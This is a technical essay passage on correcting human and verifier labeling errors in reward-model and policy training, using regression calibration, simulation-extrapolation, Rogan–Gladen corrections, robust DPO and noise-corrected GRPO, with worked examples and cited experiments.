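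Regression calibration is exact only in linear models. In logistic regression and in the models that epidemiologists use for time until disease, it is an approximation that works well when errors are modest. One rule of thumb, which Hart and colleagues applied, multiplies the squared slope by the variance of the true exposure that the calibration model does not explain. The product should be below 0.5. It was 0.008 for black smoke and 0.316 for fine particles, so they corrected both. The hazard ratio for fine particles rose from 1.17 to 1.37, and its interval widened from 0.93–1.47 to 0.86–2.17. For nitrogen dioxide the product was 2.05, and they judged any correction inappropriate. In the simulations in *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration*, which used a curved relationship between radiation dose and cancer, bias reached about 60 percent with the largest dose errors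 but otherwise stayed under 30 percent.

### Ratings as predictors

No published study appears to apply regression calibration by name to the human labels used in AI training. The nearest work is in three papers. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) applies the method to predictors that an AI system has extracted for a survival analysis. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models how variation in human labels arises. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) corrects the verdicts of AI judges but treats the human label as the truth. The rest of this section therefore draws on the theory of the method and its use in epidemiology.

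A human rating can serve as an error-prone measure of a predictor, just as a blood pressure reading can. Suppose a developer wants to know whether better answers make customers more likely to renew a subscription. Renewal is easy to record, but the developer has only quick ratings of the predictor, quality. If experts carefully score a random subsample of the answers, the developer can regress the expert scores on the quick ratings, compute the expected quality of every answer, and use that to predict renewal.

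This is an ordinary use of the method, so the usual conditions apply. The ratings must not reflect anything besides quality that affects renewal. If a friendly tone both raises ratings and keeps customers, the ratings resemble waist circumference in the insulin study, and the developer should at least include tone in both models. However, this analysis only applies to questions about renewal. A reward model has to predict quality itself, so the error is in the outcome.

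### Replacing each label with its average truth

The obvious way to apply the method to labels is to replace each one with E(true label | human label). If half of all answers are good and f and m are both 0.2, then 80 percent of approved answers and 20 percent of rejected answers are good, so each approval becomes 0.8 and each rejection becomes 0.2.

Now compare two equally common kinds of answer, one good 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Supervisors approve 38 and 62 percent of them, so their mistakes have already shrunk a true difference of 40 points to 24. After the replacement, the average labels are 0.428 and 0.572, a difference of 14.4 points. The slope is now 0.36 of the truth. It shrank by a factor of 0.6 when supervisors made mistakes, and by another 0.6 when the replacement moved the two possible labels from 0 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.8. In general,

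remaining fraction = J × (share good among approved − share good among rejected)

and this product equals the squared correlation between the human label and the true label.

The replacement can't correct a bias toward one kind of answer either. It only swaps 0 and 1 for two other numbers, so the kind of answer with the higher approval rate still has the higher average. Those numbers also depend on how many answers are good. If supervisors keep the same error rates but only 10 percent of answers are good, an approved answer is good with probability 0.31 instead of 0.8.

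Statisticians have long known the reason for the second shrinkage. Freedman (2018), in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, a talk for the STRATOS initiative, compares the effects of nondifferential error on a linear slope:

| Where the error is | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Slope shrinks | Slope right on average |
| Outcome | Slope right on average | Slope shrinks |

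Regression calibration replaces a mismeasured predictor with a value from a prediction equation. In linear regression, this turns classical error, which biases the coefficients, into Berkson error, which does not. Applying the same step to an outcome can introduce bias, because Berkson error in an outcome can bias the coefficients while classical error does not.

Freedman illustrates this with data on how the potassium content of diets varies with education. A calibration model predicted potassium content from a food questionnaire, sex and age. Among women aged 50, predicted potassium content was 6 percent higher for those with postgraduate education than for those who had finished only high school. The difference was 22 percent by an unbiased measure. The calibration model didn't include education, so its predictions missed most of the difference.

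Freedman's remedy is to estimate how the predicted value depends on the true one, predicted = a₀ + a₁ × true, then subtract a₀ from the predicted value and divide by a₁. The result has classical error, which is harmless in a continuous outcome. With the potassium data, this gave a difference of 30 percent, which overshoots the true difference but is much closer to it than 6 percent. For verdicts, the equivalent is to subtract f from the human label and divide by J.

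Epidemiologists therefore treat errors in outcomes differently from errors in predictors. In *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, Shaw and Shepherd (2026) advise that replacing a continuous outcome with its predicted value is generally a poor strategy. *mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) presents software that uses regression calibration for predictors and a separate correction for outcomes. In *An augmented likelihood approach for the Cox proportional hazards model*, a study of diet and diabetes, Boe and Shaw (2023) applied regression calibration to self-reported diet but used sensitivity and specificity for self-reported diabetes. One exception is *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018), which extends the method to continuous outcomes in linear regression, but this does not cover verdicts or preferences.

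### Including the features of the answer

The replacement works if the calibration model also includes the features x that the reward model will use. Each label then becomes E(true label | human label, x). Averaging these values over all answers with the same features gives

E[ E(true label | human label, x) | x ] = E(true label | x) = p(x)

This is the law of iterated expectations, under which the average of the group averages, weighted by group size, equals the overall average. The law holds whether or not the error is differential. For example, suppose supervisors judge plain answers with f = m = 0.2 as before, but when answers are written in a confident tone, they approve 70 percent of the bad ones and reject 5 percent of the good ones.

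| | Confident answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 30% | 70% |
| Approved by supervisors | 78% | 62% |
| Value that replaces an approval | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Value that replaces a rejection | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Average after replacement | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Confident answers score higher under the raw labels, and replacing those labels restores the correct order and difference. An approved confident answer gets about the same value as a rejected plain one. If the developer ignored tone and used the label alone, each approval would become 0.61 and each rejection 0.26, and confident answers would still score higher, 0.53 to 0.47.

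Training on these fractional labels is straightforward because the logistic loss is linear in the label. An answer labeled 0.37 counts as 37 percent of a good answer and 63 percent of a bad one. On average, the loss is the same as it would be with true labels, so the same model minimizes it. The same holds for preferences if the developer replaces each choice with the probability that A is truly better than B.

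### What the calibration model must contain

The difficulty is in obtaining those replacement values. By Bayes' rule, the value for an approval is

P(good | approved, x) = (1 − m(x)) × p(x) / [ (1 − m(x)) × p(x) + f(x) × (1 − p(x)) ]

The right-hand side contains p(x), which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. A nutrition study doesn't have this problem. To calibrate salt intake, investigators need to know how true intake relates to reported intake, age and sex, but not how salt relates to blood pressure, which is the question of the study. With labels, the calibration model and the reward model both have to describe how the true label depends on x.

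A developer could skip Bayes' rule and fit E(true label | human label, x) directly to a set of reference labels. But regressing the same reference labels on x would give an estimate of p(x) without any human labels. Human labels can then only make the estimate more precise, and only to the extent that they contain information about quality that x does not.

The table lets us estimate how much human labels might help. If we know only that an answer is plain, the variance of its true label is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If we also know the human label, the variance falls to 0.143 on average, about a third less. With an unlimited supply of human labels, 1,000 reference labels on plain answers would therefore estimate the share of good ones about as precisely as 1,470 reference labels alone. Human labels help less with confident answers, which supervisors misjudge most. The variance falls only from 0.21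 to 0.194, so 1,000 reference labels would give about the same precision as 1,080 alone.

Supervisors' labels would not help at all if supervisors judged answers purely by features that x already includes, such as length and tone. But a supervisor who runs code learns something that x may not capture, so their label can help a good deal. Labels are likely to add less of this extra information as models become better at predicting quality from x than their supervisors are at judging it.

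Leaving features out of the calibration model makes it easier to fit but brings back the bias. If the model includes topic but not tone, every approval within a topic receives the same value, so confident answers are still overrated. Boe and colleagues' rule that both models should contain the same variables is manageable in a health study with ten variables. But a reward model may use thousands of features, and a developer may have only a few hundred reference labels to estimate how the truth depends on them and on the human label.

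Shaw and Shepherd describe a similar difficulty with multiple imputation, which they recommend for errors in outcomes. This method draws several plausible true values for each record, instead of using one average, and combines the resulting analyses. They warn that a small validation sample may not support accurate imputation models, even though those models will supply most of the data. In their example, a nurse reviewed the charts of 996 mothers and children, and models fitted to those charts filled in the data for 9,339 others.

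Machine learning researchers often estimate p(x) and the error rates together instead. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) credits Raykar and colleagues (2010) with the argument that the features should jointly inform the inferred labels and the annotator model. The algorithm in *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) starts with a rough neural network and rough error rates for each annotator, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true label. It trains the network on those probabilities, re-estimates the error rates, and repeats. In effect, the network supplies the p(x) that the formula needs and improves it during training.

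This procedure needs strong assumptions instead of reference labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out a version that assumes annotators err independently of one another given the true label, and that their error rates are the same for every item. If all of them overrate confident answers, neither assumption holds. The network will then learn to predict that confident answers are good, and in the next round of Bayes' rule, that prediction will count as evidence that the annotators were right.

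## Simulation-extrapolation

Regression calibration requires a model of the true values, which a developer training a reward model doesn't have. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) requires only the size of the random error. It adds more error to the data in known steps, then extrapolates the trend in the estimates back to zero error. One version works for verdicts and preferences, but it removes only the kind of error the analyst knows how to add.

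### Adding error and extrapolating back

Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, proposed the method for measurements whose error variance σ² is "known or at least well estimated". For a predictor with classical error, it has five steps:

1. Choose several values of λ, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
2. For each λ, add random numbers with mean zero and variance λσ² to the measurements. The original error is still there, so the total error variance becomes (1 + λ)σ².
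3. Refit the outcome model to the noisier data. Repeat this with new random numbers, typically 100 times, and average the estimates.
4. Plot the averages against λ, with the original estimate at λ = 0, and fit a curve.
5. Read the curve at λ = −1, where (1 + λ)σ² is zero.

Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in a short course on measurement error, show the idea without simulated noise. The Framingham Heart Study measured blood pressure at two examinations, and the average of two readings has half the error variance of a single reading. An analyst can therefore relate heart disease to the average, then to one reading, and see how much the slope changes when the error variance doubles. Extending this trend back by the same amount of error variance gives an estimate of the slope with no error. SIMEX adds computer-generated noise to the measurements, so it doesn't need the second examination to vary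 the error. In Carroll and Ruppert's full analysis of 1,615 people, SIMEX raised the coefficient for blood pressure from 1.71 to 1.93.

The analyst doesn't need a formula for how error affects the result, so the method works with any model that can be refit. The weak point is step 5, because nobody can collect data at λ = −1 to check the curve. In a linear regression with one predictor, we know the curve's form because the slope is proportional to 1 / (var(X) + (1 + λ)σ²). In most other settings, as Shaw and Shepherd point out, the analyst has to estimate it.

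The usual choice is a quadratic, which tends to correct too little. Stefanski and Cook (1993) explain in *Simulation-Extrapolation* that the true curve often bends more sharply as λ falls toward −1, while a quadratic bends at a constant rate. With a reliability of 0.58, a quadratic fitted at the usual values of λ reaches 83 percent of the true slope. SIMEX fell short of regression calibration by about the same amount in the blood pressure example. Stefanski and Cook accept a little undercorrection because a fuller correction also makes the estimate more variable.

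### Comparison with regression calibration

Nab and Groenwold compared the two methods on simulated data modeled on their blood pressure and sodium examples. They varied the reliability of the measurement from 0.05 to 0.91, as well as the sample size, the number of replicates, and how much of the outcome the predictors explained. They changed one setting at a time and generated 5,000 datasets for each. They gave both methods correct information about the error variance.

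| | Regression calibration | SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Median bias | 0.8% | −19.0% |
| Middle half of the biases | −0.6% to 1.7% | −46.4% to −12.4% |
| Median mean squared error | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Typical coverage of 95% intervals | 95% | 85% |

In the linear models, SIMEX was biased whenever reliability was below 0.8. Larger samples narrowed its intervals around the biased estimate, so fewer of them contained the true value. With 10,000 people, only 53 percent of the intervals did.

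Much of this bias comes from the quadratic. In the logistic models with a reliability of 0.33, SIMEX estimates were 45 to 48 percent too small. Fitting a quadratic to the theoretical attenuation curve at that reliability gives a shortfall of 46 percent, so the quadratic accounts for essentially all of the bias. Carroll and Ruppert list another option, (a + bλ) / (c + λ), which is exactly the right form for linear regression and would presumably have done much better there.

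Nab and Groenwold recommend regression calibration, which seems right for a mismeasured predictor. But their comparison doesn't cover errors in a binary outcome, where the simplest form of regression calibration makes the bias worse.

### Verdicts and preferences

Adding a small random number to a verdict makes no sense, since a verdict can only be right or wrong. Kuechenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006), in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, adapted SIMEX to categories, including miscategorized outcomes. Their version, MC-SIMEX, starts from a misclassification matrix Π. For verdicts it is

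| | Truly bad | Truly good |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as rejected | 1 − f | m |
| Recorded as approved | f | 1 − m |

Multiplying Π by itself gives the error rates after two independent rounds of the same mistakes. The analyst simulates λ extra rounds, so the labels have gone through 1 + λ rounds in total, with error rates Π^(1+λ). At λ = −1 this becomes Π⁰, the identity matrix, which means no errors. Each round multiplies the remaining signal by the Youden index J, so the fraction left is J^(1+λ).

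The number of rounds can be fractional, provided J is positive. To add λ rounds, the analyst changes each rejection to an approval with probability f × (1 − J^λ) / (1 − J), and each approval to a rejection with probability m × (1 − J^λ) / (1 − J). If f and m are both 0.2, adding half a round flips about 11 percent of the labels.

Suppose supervisors flip 20 percent of verdicts at random. A second round of flips leaves 32 percent of the labels wrong, not 40, because some flips undo earlier ones, and a third leaves 39 percent wrong. The table gives the fraction of the true signal that survives each round, for this case and for 35 percent flips. It also gives the value that a quadratic through the three points reaches at λ = −1, where the correct value is 1.

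| Original flips | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Quadratic at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.936 |
| 35% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.657 |

The extrapolated value is three times the first entry, minus three times the second, plus the third. Suppose one kind of answer is good 40 percentage points more often than another. If 20 percent of labels are flipped, the measured difference is 24 points, and SIMEX corrects it to 37. If 35 percent are flipped, the measured difference is 12 points, and SIMEX corrects it only to 26. For these three values of λ, SIMEX recovers a fraction 1 − (1 − J)³ of the true difference, so it recovers less as the flip rate rises.

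An exponential curve would recover the full difference in both cases, because J^(1+λ) is exponential in λ. But a developer who knows this can get the same answer without simulation by dividing the recorded difference by J.

SIMEX could be more useful for quantities that error distorts in more complicated ways, such as a learned reward gap. A pair with a true gap of 2.20 has a learned gap of 1.05 when 20 percent of labels are flipped. One and two extra rounds of flipping reduce it to 0.59 and 0.35. Extrapolating from these three gaps back to zero error gives 1.71 with a quadratic and about 1.8 with an exponential. Both are much closer to the true gap than 1.05 is, but for a single pair the developer could get 2.20 by solving the formula for the recorded label.

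Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, tested the method on logistic regressions with 1,000 people each. The true slope was 1, and 20 percent of the outcomes were wrong. With a binary predictor, the uncorrected slope averaged 0.57. The quadratic curve raised the average to 0.90 and the exponential curve to between 0.96 and 0.97. The corrected estimates were less precise, with the standard error rising from 0.13 to between 0.21 and 0.27, depending on the curve and on how well the analyst knew the error rates.

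They also applied it to a Belgian study of children's teeth, which is much like a labeling project. Sixteen dental examiners recorded whether seven-year-olds had any tooth decay. Compared with one reference examiner in a calibration exercise, they wrongly found decay in 5 of 49 cases and missed it in 5 of 93. MC-SIMEX with these rates raised the coefficient for daily sugary drinks from 0.32 to 0.39, and its standard error from 0.074 to 0.091. The analysis pooled the sixteen examiners and used the same error rates for every child, so it would not have corrected for examiners looking harder for decay in children who drank a lot of soda.

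### What SIMEX would require of a reward model

No published work appears to apply SIMEX to the human labels used in AI training. The closest is probably *Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering* (2019), which applies MC-SIMEX to categories assigned by a clustering algorithm. The paper gets its error rates from the clustering model, and human supervisors provide no comparable model of their mistakes.

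Computing time is one obstacle. Four noise levels with 100 refits each require 400 fits, which take little time for a regression on a few thousand people. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, report that training one reward model with 8 billion parameters took 11.7 hours. At that speed, 400 runs one after another would take 195 days.

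However, most of those runs are avoidable. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) computes the effect of extra misclassification directly from powers of the matrix instead of simulating it. A developer could do something similar with fractional labels. To add one round of 20 percent flips, the developer would replace each approval with 0.8 and each rejection with 0.2. This gives the same loss as averaging over every possible set of flips. Three noise levels, including the original labels, would need three runs, or about 35 hours.

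Even so, training runs differ for reasons unrelated to labels, such as data order, and extrapolation magnifies these differences. If each of the three results has an independent error of the same size, quadratic extrapolation multiplies it by √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. Some repetition would therefore still be necessary.

The developer must also decide what to extrapolate. Epidemiologists extrapolate a coefficient with a fixed meaning, such as the effect of blood pressure. A reward model has billions of weights, and the same weight can play different roles in two separately trained networks, so a trend in its value across runs may mean nothing. Researchers sometimes average the weights of reward models fine-tuned from a common starting point, but that is less drastic than extrapolating every weight beyond the observed range.

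Extrapolating parameter by parameter can fail even in much simpler models. *Simulation-Selection-Extrapolation* (2018) tried it with the lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero. If a coefficient was nonzero at even one of the 13 noise levels, its extrapolated value was generally nonzero too. The corrected model had 174 nonzero coefficients, considerably more than it should have.

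Extrapolation makes more sense for a single number, such as the average reward gap between confident and plain answers, or the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. This improves the estimate of that number but not the reward model. To get corrected rewards, a developer could score each new answer with the models from all three noise levels and extrapolate the score gaps between answers. Policy training would then have to run three reward models instead of one, and every score would contain the magnified noise.

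### Experiments that only add noise

Several experiments on reward models have carried out the simulation half of SIMEX. Duan and colleagues flipped a random 25 percent of labels in a set of 40,000 preference pairs. The accuracy of a standard Bradley–Terry model with 2 billion parameters fell from 68.8 to 66.0 percent on held-out pairs from the same source, and from 70.3 to 61.5 percent on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Wu ran similar experiments with swapped labels.

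These researchers wanted to know how much damage noise does, or which reward model tolerates it best. They didn't project the trend back to estimate the results with error-free labels. That would have required knowing how many of the original labels were already wrong, since "0 percent noise" in these experiments means only that the researchers added none.

Guessing that rate is risky. Suppose 20 percent of the original labels are flipped. A developer who adds noise in steps matched to the assumed rate and fits an exponential will recover 75 percent of a true difference in approval rates if they assume 10 percent, and 150 percent of it if they assume 30 percent. The exponential will fit the data perfectly in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the plot that the assumed rate is wrong.

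### Why systematic error remains

SIMEX shows how a result changes as the analyst adds error. If that error is random, the value at λ = −1 estimates what the same supervisors' labels would have given without random error, but the estimate still includes any bias the supervisors share.

In the earlier example with numerical ratings, labelers overrated confident answers, which turned a slope of −0.5 into +0.7. Adding random noise to the ratings doesn't change this slope on average, because the noise is unrelated to tone. The plot of the slope against λ is therefore a flat line, and extrapolating it to λ = −1 still gives +0.7.

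With preferences, the correction can make errors worse because it enlarges a gap even when the gap is in the wrong direction. Duan and colleagues' results contain a possible example. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the standard model was right only 37.3 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. With 25 percent of its training labels flipped, it was right 43.9 percent of the time. With ten times as much data, the same flips raised accuracy from 38.0 to 40.5 percent. Accuracy probably rose because random flips weaken whatever the model has learned, including its tendency to choose the wrong answers. Extrapolating this trend back to no noise would give an accuracy below 37 percent.

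The added flips also fall in different places from real mistakes. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve by training on their own output, distinguishes two sources of labels with the same error rate. Errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged up to substantial rates, while errors concentrated where the model already fails reinforce those failures.

Nab and Groenwold consider SIMEX suitable only for random error. In *Simulation Extrapolation*, Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues take the broader view that it suits any problem in which a computer can simulate the process that generates the error. On that view, a developer could correct a bias toward confident answers by using a separate misclassification matrix for each kind of answer.

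In the example from the discussion of regression calibration, 30 percent of confident answers and 70 percent of plain ones are good, but supervisors approve 78 percent of the confident answers and 62 percent of the plain ones. If the developer adds errors to each kind at its own rates and extrapolates with a quadratic, the estimates are 57 percent for confident answers and 69 percent for plain ones. The estimates are in the right order, but they differ by only 12 points when the true difference is 40. The quadratic does badly on confident answers because J is only 0.25 for them.

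This correction requires separate error rates for confident and plain answers. With those rates, solving the formula for the recorded label gives exactly 30 and 70 percent.

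## Correcting the training objective with known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can solve for the true proportion of good answers without simulating anything. The same algebra can correct the training loss of a reward model or policy. This correction undoes the shrinkage that random mistakes cause, but it makes the estimates noisier. If most supervisors make the same mistake, the correction amplifies it.

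### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The share of people who test positive for a disease is a poor estimate of the share who have it, because some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative. The corrected estimate is

true proportion = (recorded proportion − f) / J

Software documentation from the Bristol Vaccine Centre gives the example of a test that misses 20 percent of cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people, so J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75. If 12.5 percent of people test positive, the estimated prevalence is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 10 percent.

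The formula can also return impossible values. If 3 percent of people tested positive, the estimate would be −2.7 percent. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, warns that estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Such estimates can also arise by chance in a small sample. Checking for impossible values reveals only large mistakes in the assumed error rates, because any recorded proportion between f and 1 − m gives an estimate between zero and one.

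Dividing by J multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/J². Suppose half of all answers are good and supervisors flip a fixed share of verdicts at random. The table shows how many human labels are needed to replace one true label when estimating the share of good answers.

| Flipped labels | J | Human labels per true label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 35% | 0.3 | 11 |
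| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

### Correcting the loss or the prediction

A reward model has to estimate the proportion of good answers for every combination of features, and most combinations occur only once. The correction therefore has to work on individual labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to do this for any loss function.

Let ℓ₁ be the loss that a prediction would incur if the answer were truly good, and ℓ₀ the loss if it were truly bad. We want two new losses, a for an approval and b for a rejection, that average out to the right value in both cases:

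truly good: (1 − m) × a + m × b = ℓ₁

truly bad: f × a + (1 − f) × b = ℓ₀

Solving the two equations gives

a = [(1 − f) × ℓ₁ − m × ℓ₀] / J

b = [(1 − m) × ℓ₀ − f × ℓ₁] / J

With the logistic loss, this is the same as replacing each label with (label − f) / J, which is the Rogan–Gladen formula for a single answer. If f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, an approval becomes 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.29. Neither number is a valid probability, but their average over many answers is correct. This correction moves approvals and rejections further apart, whereas regression calibration on the label alone moved them closer together and so shrank the differences a second time.

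Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of categories and called it the backward correction, because it takes one step back through the process that produced the errors. They also proposed a forward correction, which leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. If the model predicts that an answer is good with probability p̂, the developer computes the approval rate that this implies,

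predicted approval = f + J × p̂

and compares that with the human label. Suppose supervisors approve 41 percent of some kind of answer. An ordinary model learns 0.41. With the forward correction, the model fits the labels best when 0.2 + 0.7 × p̂ equals 0.41, so it learns 0.30, which is the true share.

The backward correction has the stronger guarantee. Its average loss is correct for every model, while the forward correction guarantees only that the best model is the same as with true labels, provided the model is flexible enough to represent p(x). In practice the forward correction often works better, as it did when Patrini and colleagues tested both on images and film reviews with artificial labeling errors.

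One likely reason is that the backward loss, unlike the forward loss, can fall below zero. For an approval, it equals the ordinary logistic loss minus m/J times the model's score, so it keeps falling as the score rises. Across many similar answers, approvals push the score up and rejections push it down, so it settles at a finite value. But a network that memorizes individual answers can raise the score of every approved one without limit. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links negative losses of this kind to overfitting in several related problems.

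If the model only has to make a yes-or-no decision, Natarajan and colleagues offer the simpler remedy of moving the cutoff. An answer is more likely good than bad when its chance of approval exceeds f + J/2. With f = 0.4 and m = 0, the right cutoff is 70 percent rather than 50.

All of these methods need f and m. A developer can estimate them from reference labels, but Patrini and colleagues also describe a way to estimate them without any. They assume that some items certainly belong to each category. An answer that is certainly good must have an approval rate of 1 − m, so the developer can estimate m from the answers with the highest predicted approval. This fails if supervisors like polished wrong answers even more than correct ones, because the answers with the highest predicted approval will then be wrong.

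### Robust DPO

The backward correction carries over to preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it puts τ × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) into the Bradley–Terry formula as each answer's score. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, assumes that a share ε of preferences are random flips and minimizes

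[(1 − ε) × loss(recorded preference) − ε × loss(opposite preference)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the backward loss with f and m both equal to ε.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly different losses push the policy toward the recorded preference. If the policy's scores give that preference a probability of p, ordinary DPO pushes with a weight of 1 − p. Robust DPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to that weight, which is one third when the error rate ε is 0.2. It therefore keeps pushing the policy even on pairs the policy already fits almost perfectly.

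An older variant, cDPO, subtracts ε from the weight instead. At ε = 0.2, the weight reaches zero when p reaches 0.8, which keeps the policy from becoming overconfident. But cDPO doesn't undo the flips. Its loss is the same as ordinary DPO's would be after another round of random flips, so it shrinks the learned gaps a second time.

For a pair with a true probability of 0.90 and 20 percent flips, the recorded probability is 0.74. Robust DPO recovers (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 0.90, and the gap returns from 1.05 to 2.20. The result depends heavily on the assumed flip rate:

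| Assumed flips | Corrected probability | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 20% (true rate) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 1.10 | No finite value |

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the developer assumes that 30 percent of labels are flipped, no true probability can produce a recorded 0.74, and training will widen the gap until something else stops it. Underestimating the rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place but is still better than no correction.

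### Noise-corrected GRPO

Most experiments with these corrections have trained policies on mathematics problems, where researchers can check the final answers. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Rad and colleagues analyzed. It compares each answer with the others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

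*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) replaces each recorded reward r with (r − f) / J, which equals the true reward on average. This has no effect in standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting f lowers each reward and the average by the same amount, and dividing by J also divides the standard deviation by J, so both steps cancel. The paper therefore either divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation or uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

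In Dr. GRPO, f still cancels, and the correction multiplies the reward part of the update by 1/J. This gives the same optimum as leaving the rewards alone and multiplying the penalty for drifting from the reference model by J. If all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction can restore the balance between reward and penalty, but it can't change which answers get higher rewards.

Restoring that balance may still be worthwhile. Rad and colleagues predicted that noise with a positive J would mainly slow learning. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, noisy rewards also lead to a less accurate final policy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a similar result from experiments with two small models. Injected errors lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, and the gap persisted when the policy wrote many more answers per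 prompt.

El Mansouri and colleagues first randomly flipped correct rewards at known rates and trained small models with Dr. GRPO on the same kind of problems. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Model | f | m | True rewards | Noisy rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
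| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 65.7 | 50.2 | 54.7 |

The correction helped in every row of the table, but usually recovered only part of the loss. On harder problems, a model with 4 billion parameters fell from 52.2 to 24.9 percent at error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, and the correction brought it back to 31.6. In one row, the corrected rewards beat the true ones by more than 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. The original penalty may instead have been too strong for that model, in which case a larger reward signal would have helped even without noise.

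They then took rewards from real reward models. To estimate f and m, they set aside 20 percent of the training problems and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them. One reward model approved 2 percent of the altered answers and rejected 39 percent of the correct ones. The other approved 22 percent and rejected 32 percent. Correcting for these rates raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. In programming, where the reward model approved 53 percent of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

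The smaller gains are hard to tell apart from chance. With standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the version of the correction that, by their own analysis, should cancel out and produce the same updates as no correction. Accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent with one reward model and rose from 72.4 to 73.1 percent with the other. The 3.7-point drop probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs, although they read it as evidence that the adjustment to the standard deviation is necessary.

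Their estimates of the error rates were also fairly rough. With 747 good and 747 spoiled answers, their 95 percent bound on the error in J was 0.108, or about a fifth of J for either reward model. This matters less in policy training than in the preference example, because a misjudged J only changes the size of the update. The bound also doesn't account for the fact that spoiled answers may be easier or harder to detect than the policy's own mistakes.

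In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a backward and a forward correction for policy training. The forward correction requires only m, because it is meant to get the direction of the update right, not its size. They estimate m during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the artificial errors depended on the answer's format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

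### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

These experiments mostly used errors that fit the correction's assumptions. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested errors that violate them by replacing the answer keys of mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. An earlier study had built such a dataset, but Zhu and Kang rechecked it with a stronger model and by hand, and found that 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right or unusable. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

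They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data in which half of the keys were wrong. They tried GRPO and five alternatives, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they supplied with the true error rates. None of the alternatives beat GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

The true rates didn't help because they were averages over two kinds of problem. When the key is right, the checker makes no mistakes, so J is 1. When the key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct solution and approves any solution that repeats the key's mistake, so J is negative whenever the policy makes that mistake. A correction with one pair of rates gives approved solutions a higher reward than rejected ones on every problem, so it still rewards the wrong answer on the half of the problems where the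 key is wrong.

The policy also learns these errors easily. When every answer key was wrong, its average reward was 149 percent higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to produce those wrong answers, but its accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark ended 9 points lower.

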